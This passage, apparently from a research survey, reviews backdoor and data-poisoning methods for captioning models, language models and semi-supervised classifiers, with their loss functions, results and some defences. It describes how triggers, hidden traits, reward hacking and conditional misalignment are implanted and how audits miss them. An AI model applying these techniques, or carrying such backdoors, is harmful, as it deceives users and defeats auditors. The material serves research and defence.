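$$L=\ell\big(M'(\tau(x)),\,t\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(M'(x),\,M(x)\big).$$

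The first term trains $M'$ to predict the target label $t$ on the triggered input $\tau(x)$. The second penalises $M'$ when its prediction on the clean input differs from $M$'s.

Distillation trains a model to copy another model's outputs instead of the correct answers. Suppose that an image-captioning model gives the next word a probability of 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "puppy" and 0.1 for everything else. If the caption in the data says "dog", the ordinary loss pushes that word's probability towards 1, while distillation keeps all three probabilities where they are. If $p_k$ is the original model's probability for word $k$ and $q_k$ is the new model's, the gradient for that word's score is $q_k-p_k$. This is zero at the start, when the two models are identical, and grows only as the new model drifts. The ordinary loss changes the model immediately, which is a disadvantage if the attacker's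 data differ from the data the model learned from.

Garg and colleagues also limited how far each parameter could move from its original value. With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a limit of 0.01 gave a backdoor that worked on 99.8% of images, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.5% to 89.8%. With a limit of 0.002, the backdoor worked on only 18% of images and ordinary accuracy fell to 86.8%. With no limit, the three networks they tried lost 0.4 to 1.3 points of accuracy, so the second term at best reduced the loss without preventing it. In a text classifier, raising $\lambda$ improved ordinary accuracy but weakened the backdoor. They report no run that used correct labels in place of the original model's predictions, so their results don't isolate the benefit of distillation.

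### Captions that still describe the image

In image captioning, the attacker may want the triggered output to look normal too. In two such attacks, *TrojVLM* and VLOOD, a small patch on the image makes the model insert a fixed phrase into an otherwise accurate caption. Both train only the adapter between the image encoder and the language model. *TrojVLM* (2024) reports that the ordinary next-word loss alone can produce nonsense such as "eating a spoon", or a caption that repeats the phrase.

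Its remedy is a semantic preservation loss, which applies to both clean and triggered images. For each position in the caption, the loss compares the model's predicted embedding with the embedding of the correct word, and it falls as their cosine similarity rises. Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so predicting "puppy" instead of "dog" adds less to the loss than predicting "spoon".

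*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025), a dissertation that includes both attacks, compares training with and without this term. The term raised the CIDEr score of captions for triggered images, computed after removing the inserted phrase, by 2.3 to 5.9 points. It raised the ASR by at most 1.5 points, because the ASR was already at least 96% without it. The term therefore mainly improves the captions and has little effect on reliability.

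Part of the quality may also come from additional training. The model's score on clean images rose from 113.5 before backdoor training to between 114.7 and 116.9 afterward. The comparison without the extra term covers only triggered images, so it does not show whether the term improved captions for clean images.

### VLOOD and its changing weights

VLOOD is for an attacker who has the finished model but not its training data. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data*, trained it on 3,000 image-caption pairs from a different dataset and a triggered copy of each. The loss has four terms:

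$$L=(1-\lambda)\,(L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{CKP}})+\lambda\,(L_{\text{poison}}+L_{\text{CCP}}).$$

$L_{\text{CKP}}$, for "clean knowledge preservation", is a distillation loss that keeps the outputs for clean images close to the original model's. $L_{\text{CCP}}$, for "conceptual consistency preservation", measures the distance between predicted and correct word embeddings in triggered captions. After each pass through the data, the training code updates the balance:

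$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+(P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{poison}}),$$

where $P$ measures performance on each kind of example. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and the scores are 0.9 and 0.7, $\lambda$ rises to 0.8, so the poisoned examples gain weight because the model does worse on them. Lyu and colleagues compute these scores from cross-entropy, which rises as performance falls. With that sign, the rule would do the opposite of what they describe. The formula also does not keep $\lambda$ below 1, above which training would make ordinary captions worse.

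The table shows the effect of each part on Flickr8k captions, where the original model scored 113.5.

| Training | CIDEr, clean images | False activation rate | CIDEr, triggered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary losses only | 111.9 | 62.7% | 111.4 | 99.9% |
| With CKP | 114.0 | 0% | 111.6 | 0% |
| With CCP | 107.6 | 85.2% | 109.5 | 99.9% |
| With CKP and CCP | 114.1 | 0% | 111.6 | 0% |
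| With changing weights | 104.0 | 0% | 109.7 | 99.9% |
| All three | 115.0 | 0% | 110.7 | 99.9% |

With ordinary losses, the model inserted the phrase for nearly two thirds of clean images. Distillation at a fixed weight stopped this but also removed the backdoor, possibly because the distillation loss outweighed the others. Using changing loss weights alone produced a backdoor that fired only on triggered images, but made the captions worse. Adding the two preservation terms then raised the caption score by 11 points.

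The CCP term is meant to keep triggered captions faithful to the image, but there is little evidence that it helps. Triggered captions scored slightly higher with ordinary losses than in either of the runs that used the term and produced a working backdoor. This may be partly because the term passes the distance $S$ through a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-S})$, whose slope falls from 0.25 at $S=0$ to about 0.00005 at $S=10$. $S$ adds up differences over every dimension of an embedding, so it can easily be large, and the term would then have almost no gradient.

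A second set of runs in the dissertation casts doubt on the first. Lyu kept the changing weights but replaced both preservation terms with second copies of the ordinary losses, and the false activation rate was 98.5%. This objective is twice the loss from the "changing weights" row of the table, where the rate was 0%, and doubling a loss changes at most the step size. Nearly identical objectives therefore gave opposite results. Unless some other setting differed, a single run with ordinary losses is weak evidence of what the missing terms do.

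The complete method looks more stable. Starting $\lambda$ at five values from 0.2 to 1 always led to an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99.6% with no false activations, though training took 18 passes through the data from the lowest value and only three from the highest. VLOOD preserved ordinary behaviour less well on question answering, where its scores on two datasets fell from 45.0 to 39.4 and from 66.1 to 60.9.

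VLOOD preserved caption quality less well in a later comparison. When Shen and colleagues applied it to LLaVA, the model's CIDEr score on COCO fell from 137.8 to 108.3, by far the largest drop among their five comparison attacks. VLOOD's use of data from another dataset may explain much of that drop.

### Changing an internal concept

The auxiliary objectives so far accompany poisoned examples. Shen and colleagues' first attack, Concept-Thresholding Poisoning, uses poisoned captions with a large loss weight, but their second, CGUB, uses no poisoned examples. CGUB is meant to stop a model from naming something, such as a cat, without showing it any captions about cats during the backdoor training. The trigger is the presence of a cat in the picture.

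The method attaches a temporary second output branch, called a concept bottleneck, to the captioning model. The branch first converts the model's internal state into the strengths of 100 named concepts, such as "soft fur" or "floppy ears", and then predicts the next word from those strengths alone. Once the researchers have trained it, they read off which concepts contribute most to the word "cat". They select the top 20 and train the model with

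$$L=\mathrm{MSE}(A,\hat A)+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,L_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_{\text{sup}}\,L_{\text{branch}}.$$

$A$ holds the concept strengths at each position in the caption, and $\hat A$ is a copy with the selected concepts set to zero. The two differ only in the selected concepts, so the first term is proportional to the sum of those concepts' squared strengths, and lowering this term suppresses them. The second term keeps the outputs of the original and temporary branches similar, which helps transfer the change to the original branch. The third term trains the temporary branch to keep producing correct captions. The researchers discard the temporary branch afterwards.

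They tested the models on COCO images that a clean model captions with the word "cat", and counted a success when the backdoored model's caption omitted it. The reported counts imply 176 such images. A language model then sorted the successes by what had happened to the word.

| Training data | CIDEr, before → after | ASR | Another thing named | Synonym used | Word simply missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
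| Flickr8k | 104.8 → 96.6 | 34.1% | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| Flickr30k | 94.0 → 91.2 | 70.5% | 107 | 0 | 17 |
| COCO | 137.9 → 118.5 | 98.9% | 126 | 26 | 22 |

The success rate on COCO falls from almost perfect to 84% without the 26 successes that used a synonym such as "kitten", which is still a correct description. The caption score also drops most on COCO, by 14%. Shen and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help the attack generalise, but COCO also matches the test images, so dataset size may not be the reason.

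The target word was "absent from the training data" only in the backdoor stage, where the researchers removed captions containing it. The earlier stage, which trained the concept branch and the model's connector, used unfiltered data, and the original model could already recognise cats.

The change transfers only partly to the original branch. With Flickr8k, the temporary branch omitted "cat" 98.9% of the time and the original branch 34.1%. Setting $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ to zero reduced the original branch's rate to 12.5%. Without the third term, the captions became nonsense. The suppression also affected other words, raising the omission rate from 20% to 80% for "mouse" and from 52% to 97% for "teddy", while the rates for "bus" and "balcony" hardly changed. The rates for "mouse" are multiples of 20%, so they may come from very few images.

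On Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, the ASR was 55% for "cat" and 99% for "black", and the CIDEr score fell from 108.9 to about 90 in both cases. The ASR for "black" is less impressive than it looks, because a caption can leave out a colour and still be accurate.

When the word may appear in the training data, direct poisoning is simpler and more effective. Replacing "dog" with random words in the captions gave an attack success rate of 100%, but lowered the caption score by 23%. Concept suppression is therefore useful mainly to an attacker who has no examples of the concept they want to hide.

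### The added term or better tuning?

The comparison for Trojan Attention Loss is fairly direct because Lyu and colleagues ran each attack with and without the term under the same settings. Increases such as from 22% to 100%, averaged over three seeds, are too large to dismiss as chance. They did not compare the term with a simpler change, such as a larger weight on the poisoned examples or longer training. A larger weight would probably do little when the labels are correct and the ordinary gradient is already close to zero, but this needs an experiment.

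The captioning results depend more on tuning. VLOOD's headline caption score of 115.0 was the highest its developers got across seven dataset sizes and five trigger sizes, and they seem to have used the same test images throughout. They ran the competing attacks with the settings from the original papers. In a separate set of 24 runs with different patch sizes and positions, VLOOD averaged 111.0, and the run with apparently the same patch size and position as the headline result scored 111.5. The original model scored 113.5, so whether VLOOD fully preserves caption quality or slightly reduces it depends on the run. A difference of a few points is therefore too small to rank two auxiliary terms.

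CGUB's ASR also depends heavily on the weight $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$. On Flickr8k, it ranged from 12.5% to 35.2% for "cat" and from 41% to 76% for "woman" as the weight varied. A weight of 90 was best for "cat" but worst for "woman", so an attacker could not simply reuse a weight that worked for another word.

### From small classifiers to large generators

The clearest evidence for an auxiliary objective comes from small text classifiers. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test systems that generate text. Their closest test used GPT-2, a small generative model that they trained to classify, with five of the ten attacks. With correct labels and 1% of the data poisoned, the auxiliary objective raised GPT-2's average ASR over the three tasks from 48% to 71%. This gain was somewhat smaller than BERT's, which went from 51% to 80% on the same attacks and tasks. For StyleBkd on news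 topics, GPT-2's ASR fell slightly, from 26.3% to 24.0%.

One reason to expect a difference is that each token in GPT-2, as in most large language models, can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the trigger is at position $t$ of $n$, only the last $n-t+1$ tokens can give it any weight, and the average attention to it cannot exceed

$$\frac{n-t+1}{n}.$$

For a trigger at position 81 of 100, the limit is 0.2. In BERT, the limit is always 1 because every token can attend to every other. In a generative model, the loss therefore depends on the trigger's position and can have less effect when the trigger comes late.

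An auxiliary loss may also have less to improve in generative models. The 75 generative models that Masiak and colleagues backdoored with a fixed tag all reached an ASR of at least 94% under the ordinary loss, and *TrojVLM* reached 96% without its extra term. Similarly, the attention loss made little difference to BERT when the trigger was a rare word and the poisoned examples had wrong labels. Its large gains came when the labels were correct, and that setting has no close equivalent when the target is a fixed phrase the model would never otherwise produce.

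## Why can more clean data strengthen a backdoor?

What a model learns from poisoned examples depends on the clean examples around them as well as on the loss. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean examples made little difference to a backdoor, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can strengthen one. In its experiments, poisoned examples had little or no effect alone but produced a backdoor when mixed with similar clean examples that lacked the trigger. The researchers named the effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose practitioners claim that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

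### German answers from lists of numbers

Clarke and colleagues' main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on text with no visible connection to the trait. They told the teacher, an open-weight language model called Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Every request came from a user called Michael, and this name was the trigger. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the training data contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The student was a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B.

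They then asked each student ten ordinary questions, repeating each question five times per name. Students trained only on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. Students trained on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time, but never used German for other names or when no name was given.

The researchers also fixed the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. German answers to Michael rose from 0% with no poisoned lists to 58.7% with 30% poisoned, then fell back to 0% when every list was poisoned. The exact peak is uncertain, since a second set of runs with newly generated data peaked at 46.0%, with 35% poisoned.

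Adding clean lists to a fixed number of poisoned ones also lengthens training, but longer training alone does not seem to explain the first result. Students trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture never answered in German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate was at most 4.0%, and German was about as common for names absent from the training data as for Michael. These controls cover only the two ends of the curve, but the experiment with 30,000 lists controls for training length in the middle, because every run had the same number of steps.

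The trigger was also essential. Removing the names from all examples in nine settings reduced the rate of German answers to 0% in every one, including some where it had been above 90%.

### How clean examples shift the credit

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the data do not show which of them goes with German. Regularisation, a preference for small changes to the original model, determines which one the model associates with German.

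Suppose that the task is a feature of size 3, the trigger a feature of size 1, and the poisoned data call for one unit of the trait. The model multiplies the features by coefficients $\beta_{\text{task}}$ and $\beta_{\text{trig}}$, so it needs

$$3\beta_{\text{task}}+\beta_{\text{trig}}=1.$$

Many pairs satisfy this. The one with the smallest sum of squares is $\beta_{\text{task}}=0.3$ and $\beta_{\text{trig}}=0.1$. The task then contributes $3\times0.3=0.9$ of the trait and the trigger contributes 0.1. A chat prompt that mentions Michael but contains no number list therefore produces only a tenth of the trait.

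Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which adds the requirement $3\beta_{\text{task}}=0$. The only solution is now $\beta_{\text{trig}}=1$, so the trait depends entirely on the trigger.

The full model is a ridge regression, which balances the fit to the data against a penalty on the squared coefficients. Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the contributions of the two features on a poisoned example, and $\theta$ the amount of the trait there. Leaving out noise, the model minimises

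$$n_p\,(\theta-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2+(a+q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2+c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2,$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The number $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The penalties $a$ and $c$ are inversely proportional to the squares of the feature sizes, so sizes 3 and 1 give $c=9a$. Clean examples simply add $q\,n_c$ to $a$, so they act like a heavier penalty on crediting the task. Setting both derivatives to zero gives the share of the trait credited to the trigger:

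$$L=\frac{b_{\text{trig}}}{\theta}=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

Without clean data, $L$ stays below $a/(a+c)$ however many poisoned examples there are. For sizes 3 and 1 this limit is 10%, which agrees with the simpler calculation. Clarke and colleagues assume that a name is a much smaller feature than a whole task, which puts the limit near zero. With their illustrative constants ($a=50$, $c=1{,}500$) and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples.

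The formula also accounts for other results. If there are too few poisoned examples, $c/n_p$ is large and no amount of clean data can make up for it. Unrelated clean data has $q=0$ and does nothing. For a fixed total, $L$ is highest at an intermediate poisoned share, approximately

$$x^*=\frac{\sqrt q}{1+\sqrt q}.$$

This last prediction fits the exact numbers less well. The clean and poisoned lists came from the same templates, so $q$ should be close to 1 and the peak close to 50%. The observed peaks at 30% and 35% would require a $q$ of only about 0.2 to 0.3.

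Clean images had the opposite effect in clean-label poisoning. Clean images of the target class have the target label without the trigger, so the model relied more on their ordinary features, which compete with the trigger. A clean number list instead weakens the model's association between the task and the trait, because it shows the task without the trait.

The Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning (1972) describes a similar effect. When a light and a tone together precede food, a strong association between the light and food limits how strongly the animal associates the tone with food. Showing the light without food weakens the light's association and allows the tone's to grow stronger.

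Clarke and colleagues also measured how far the internal activity of two students had moved from the original model's, along the direction in which an instruction to answer in German moves it. In the student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, the shift was 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names, too small to appear in the answers. In the student trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 units for Michael, and the shift for other names was nearly at right angles to the German direction. These results fit the explanation, but they come from only two students.

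### Digits, birds and reward hacking

To check whether the effect was specific to subliminal learning, the researchers also ran three experiments without a teacher model. The first used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The training set also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

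After training on this data, the network classified 83.5% of the digits 0 to 4 as 7 even without the patch, because it had learned to associate the label with the digits themselves. It classified only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this rate to 60.5%, while at most 0.3% of test digits without the patch were classified as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the extra images strengthened the backdoor only when they showed the digits used in the poison.

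Every run had 1,500 steps, so the network trained on each poisoned image about 38 times without the clean digits and only about 8 times with 9,000 of them. On the digits 0 to 4, the patch nearly always produced a 7 with or without clean data, and the clean images only removed false activations. The clean images created a new backdoor only on digits that the poison never included.

The second experiment used 208 bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. Earlier work found that training on such names can make a model answer unrelated questions as if it lived in the 19th century. In the poisoned examples, the model answers Michael with these names, while in the clean examples it answers James or Alice with names still in use. After training on 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed the 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. With 20,000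 clean examples added, the rate rose to 71.9%, and it was 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model.

These percentages are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers that the model had counted in related Gemma runs, 55.5% showed a coherent persona. Many of the rest contained scattered archaic phrases, which also appeared only for Michael, so the backdoor is real but weaker than the percentages suggest.

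The third experiment concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task well. The poisoned examples showed reward hacking under an inoculation prompt, which explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour during training. Developers use such prompts so that the model associates the behaviour with the request and behaves normally without it. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt.

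The researchers then asked unrelated questions and counted harmful or otherwise misaligned answers. Under the inoculation prompt, the rate was 4.3% for the untrained model, 6.7% after training on poisoned examples alone, and 15.7% when 20% of the examples were poisoned. Under the assistant prompt, it stayed near 4%. A prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but did not describe reward hacking produced a rate of 9.5%, so the trigger was not limited to the exact wording. This effect is much smaller than the others, but it involves a method that developers use for safety.

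### Which clean examples work?

The researchers replaced the clean data in all three language-model experiments. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The share of poisoned data is constant within each experiment, except in the last row for birds.

| Experiment | Clean data | Target behaviour with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| German numbers | Number lists | 33.6% |
| | Half number lists, half general instructions | 10.4% or 28.4%, depending on who wrote the answers |
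| | General instructions only | 0% |
| Bird names | Modern names for the same birds | 60.1% |
| | Historical names still in use | 39.8% |
| | General instructions, in separate runs | At most 0.5% |
| Reward hacking | The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| | General instructions | 9.7% |
| | Mathematics problems | 6.0% |

Closer matches generally gave stronger backdoors, as the regression model predicts. Unrelated data did not cancel the effect as long as some closely matched examples remained.

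The matched clean examples that Masiak and colleagues used may be one reason why all 75 of their backdoors worked.

### Where the effect weakens or fails

With enough poisoned examples, a backdoor can form without clean data. Gemma never answered in German after training on 15,000 poisoned lists alone, even with 50 passes through them. At the end of ten passes through 100,000 different poisoned lists, it answered Michael in German 54% to 84% of the time, and with 200,000 it always did. The regression model cannot explain this, because in that model $L$ stays near zero without clean data, however many poisoned examples there are.

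It also does not explain what happened when the researchers added Michael's name only after the teacher had written the lists. In that case, 30,000 poisoned lists alone were enough for Qwen to answer Michael in German 28% to 70% of the time.

Too little poison also prevents the effect. With 100,000 clean lists and 400 poisoned ones, Qwen gave no German answers. With 500 poisoned lists, the rate of German answers was 18.0% at the end of training, and with 1,500 it was 70.0%. The threshold seems to depend on how often poison appears in a batch. With 500 poisoned lists, training never implanted the backdoor at batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, but sometimes did at 128 and 256, where a batch held roughly one poisoned list on average. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of steps on poisoned data, but this does not predict the result, since smaller batches spread the same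 lists over more steps. When poison is this scarce, more clean data weakens the backdoor again.

The choice of optimiser also affects the result. Gemma never learned the German backdoor when trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. In the bird experiment, plain gradient descent transferred a weak persona that did not depend on the name. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that these runs may have been too short. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that plain gradient descent can transfer a hidden trait if there is enough data.

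They also trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, without a trigger or clean data. A student whose parameters could all change freely named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. The rate was 87% with the most restricted form of LoRA, which limits the change to each weight matrix to a single direction. This supports the idea that regularisation affects where a hidden trait ends up. But the preference appeared in ordinary conversation after training on number lists alone, which casts doubt on the assumption that a trait attributed to the task stays within the task.

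Clarke and colleagues did not find the effect in every dataset. Training on risky financial advice made models misaligned even without clean data, and adding general instructions to the training data mainly removed the misalignment on prompts without the trigger. Their language-model results come from two small models, trained almost always with LoRA on data built for the purpose. Apart from the reworded inoculation prompt, they did not test inputs that resemble the trigger, such as similar names, so the false activation rate on these inputs is unknown.

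### When clean data dilutes the poison

Clean data does weaken some poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) hid a liking for a religion, a country or a politician in short answers to ordinary questions. In the runs that varied the amount of poison, the behaviour had no trigger and was meant to appear everywhere. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. A reader's comment on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a follow-up post by the same researchers, suggests that clean answers "push back" against a trait that should appear everywhere but provide no evidence against a behaviour tied to a rare trigger.

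Adding clean data can also turn general misbehaviour into a backdoor. Training GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed this code with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in every mixture with up to 90% flawed code. But when the system prompt asked for answers in a code template, the rate was 22.3% with 20% flawed code and 25.0% with 90%. The clean conversations suppressed the behaviour on ordinary prompts but not on prompts with the code template, which nobody had deliberately chosen as a trigger.

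Here, unlike with the German answers, the overall rate with the cue rose steadily with the share of flawed code. On some individual questions, though, the rate peaked at intermediate shares. For these, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares. The confidence intervals at the peak and the low point did not overlap, so the peaks are unlikely to be due to chance.

### The limits of testing data in isolation

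Two datasets with the same poisoning rate can therefore produce backdoors of very different strength. In the German experiment with Gemma, 750 poisoned lists in a set of 30,000 had no effect, while 2,500 in a set of 100,000, also a 2.5% rate, produced German answers to Michael up to 92% of the time in a single run. The number of poisoned examples, the number of clean ones and how closely the two match all affect the result.

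This is a problem for anyone who tests a dataset by training a model on it alone. An auditor who did this with the 5,000 German-teacher lists would find nothing, even by asking questions as Michael, and would see only integers when reading the lists. The same lists could then create a backdoor in a model that a customer trains on a larger collection containing them. It would be better to test a model trained on the planned mixture, but the auditor would still miss the backdoor unless they happened to include the trigger. In the reward-hacking experiment, the poison is visible, but the poisoned examples could still seem nearly harmless if tested alone.

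Deleting suspicious examples can also fail to remove an unwanted behaviour. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted behaviours that Google's Gemini had picked up from fine-tuning data, such as confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with answers from another model removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. The replacements may have worked because they supplied counterexamples, which deletion cannot do.

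This kind of contrast can arise without an attacker. Developers sometimes train one model on the answers of several specialised models. If one of those has an unwanted trait, its subject area could serve as the trigger and the other models' answers as the clean data. An evaluation that left out that subject would not detect the trait. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal where an example came from, such as templates and tags, before mixing sources. They have not tested this as a defence. Removing the names prevented the German backdoor in all nine settings, but in that experiment the researchers knew which feature to remove.

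## Do the methods work when few or no examples are labelled?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, each poisoned example came with an answer for the model to learn, such as a class label, a caption or a reply. (CGUB, which suppressed a word missing from its training captions, was a partial exception.) Many models learn mostly from data without such answers, because labelling takes human work and unlabelled images are easy to collect. An attacker who adds images to such a dataset can choose what they show, but not the label the model learns to give them.

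### How a model labels its own data

Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. FixMatch, a widely used method, can reach about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40 labelled images and about 50,000 unlabelled ones.

FixMatch trains on the labelled images in the usual way. For each unlabelled image, it makes a lightly altered copy, for example by flipping or cropping it, and asks the model for that copy's class. If the model's probability for its top class passes a threshold, that class becomes the image's pseudo-label. FixMatch then distorts the same image heavily and trains the model to give the distorted copy the pseudo-label. For a batch of $n$ unlabelled images, the loss is

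$$L=L_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda_u\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}m_i\,\ell\big(f_\theta(u_i'),\hat y_i\big),$$

where $u_i'$ is the distorted copy, $\hat y_i$ the pseudo-label and $\lambda_u$ the weight on unlabelled data. The factor $m_i$ is 1 if the model's confidence passed the threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.95, an image that the model considers 97% likely to be a horse becomes a training example for "horse", while one at 90% has no effect on that step. The model makes new pseudo-labels throughout training, so an image's label can change.

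### The poisoned image must earn its label

An attacker who wants triggered images classified as horses, but doesn't control the labels, cannot label a triggered dog "horse". The model assigns the pseudo-label instead, and it will probably assign "dog". If the attacker adds the trigger to pictures from many classes, the trigger will appear with many different pseudo-labels, and the model will learn that the trigger predicts none of them.

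*The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2022) tested an earlier attack, DeHiB, with an attacker who could add only unlabelled images. DeHiB changes the pixels of images from other classes so that a model mistakes them for the target class. With 0.2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it succeeded about 1% of the time against five semi-supervised methods. The heavy distortions used in training disrupted the pixel changes, so the images did not get the target pseudo-label. The original version of DeHiB, which assumes access to the victim's labelled data, succeeded 11% to 36% of the time.

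The attacker can instead put the trigger on images that really belong to the target class, as in clean-label poisoning. The model first learns the class from the labelled examples and gives the poisoned images the right pseudo-label. Training starts to reinforce the link between the trigger and that label only after this step. The trigger must also survive the distortions, so Shejwalkar and colleagues used a faint grid that covers the whole image, which means any crop still contains part of it.

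Their comparison with ordinary supervised training separates these two requirements. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 for three triggers, all placed on images of the target class. One of them, Narcissus, is a pattern optimised to raise a model's confidence in that class.

| Trigger | Labels supplied, no heavy distortion | Labels supplied, heavy distortion | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patches | 83.4% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
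| Narcissus | 100% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Grid | 99.8% | 88.9% | 88.1% |

The poisoning rate was 0.2%, except for the small patches with supplied labels, where it was 5%. Heavy distortion alone defeated the small patches. Narcissus still worked under the distortion but failed when the model generated the labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that the model did not give its images the target pseudo-label, although this is a little surprising because the images really belong to the target class.

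The grid achieved an attack success rate above 80% in 14 of the 18 combinations of dataset and semi-supervised method tested, and between 50% and 57% in the other four. Nearly all the tests poisoned 0.2% of the data, which is 100 images for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

Other results suggest that the pseudo-label matters. During FixMatch training, the ASR rose shortly after the poisoned images began to get the target pseudo-label. Success was usually lower for target classes that the model recognised poorly, such as two with accuracies of 72% and 65%. Adding more poison eventually weakened the backdoor, because some of the extra images got other pseudo-labels.

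### A tipping point in training

Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied how hard the poisoned images should be to classify. They trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and poisoned 500 images of the target class, or 1% of the data, by adding a pattern to all four corners. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry had suggested this trigger in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* because flipping does not change it and random crops still show part of it. To vary the difficulty, Connor and Emanuele altered the images by different amounts, either with small pixel changes that mislead a classifier or by blending in an image of another class. For comparison, they trained networks on the same kind of poisoned images with correct labels.

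| Pixel changes | ASR, labels supplied | ASR, FixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 73.7% |
| Moderate | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Strong | Higher still | Attack fails |

These are averages over five target classes. The highest average that Connor and Emanuele report for any setting is 96.9%.

With supplied labels, images that were harder to classify gave a stronger backdoor, as in the clean-label experiments on supervised networks. With pseudo-labels, moderate changes to the images helped, but strong changes scattered the pseudo-labels across many classes, and the model learned to ignore the trigger. Replacing 25 of the 500 moderately altered images with strongly altered ones made the backdoor slightly stronger, but replacing 125 made it fail.

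The success with unaltered images is harder to explain, since such images usually work poorly as poison when the labels are supplied. FixMatch's heavy distortions may make an image's ordinary features less reliable while leaving the corner pattern visible. Turner and colleagues made a similar conjecture about cropping and flipping. Success also varies widely between target classes, which the average does not show.

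The ASR stayed low for many steps, then rose quickly and remained high. As it rose, nearly all the poisoned images got the target pseudo-label, including some that the model had confidently assigned to other classes. Once the model has learned even a weak link between the trigger and the target class, the trigger raises the model's confidence in that class. More poisoned images then pass the threshold with the target label, which strengthens the link further.

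Connor and Emanuele suggest that a defender could exploit this by removing images whose pseudo-labels change rapidly. They tested the attack but not this defence.

### Blurring, exclusion and mixing

*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-part defence for semi-supervised training. The defence blurs the images to weaken triggers made of fine, repeated patterns. Early in training, it replaces the usual loss on unlabelled images with complementary learning, which teaches the model which classes an image does not belong to. Learning to exclude every other class is harder than linking a trigger to one class, so the trigger is less useful as a shortcut. Later, the defence blends unlabelled images with labelled ones and gives the labelled image more weight, so the trigger appears alongside many labels.

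Wang and colleagues report that the defence cut the average ASR from 84.7% to 1.8%. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, it cut the grid trigger's ASR from 93.8% to 2.5%. The best of four general-purpose defences left the ASR at 59.8% and reduced ordinary accuracy by almost eight percentage points.

The table shows what each part does against the grid trigger. Each cell gives the ASR, then the accuracy on ordinary images.

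| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 93.8%, 94.2% | 91.8%, 71.1% |
| With blurring | 8.9%, 92.6% | 11.2%, 59.4% |
| With complementary learning | 1.2%, 86.4% | 0.2%, 53.1% |
| With mixing | 26.7%, 93.9% | 53.8%, 70.4% |
| With all three | 2.5%, 93.4% | 3.2%, 65.4% |

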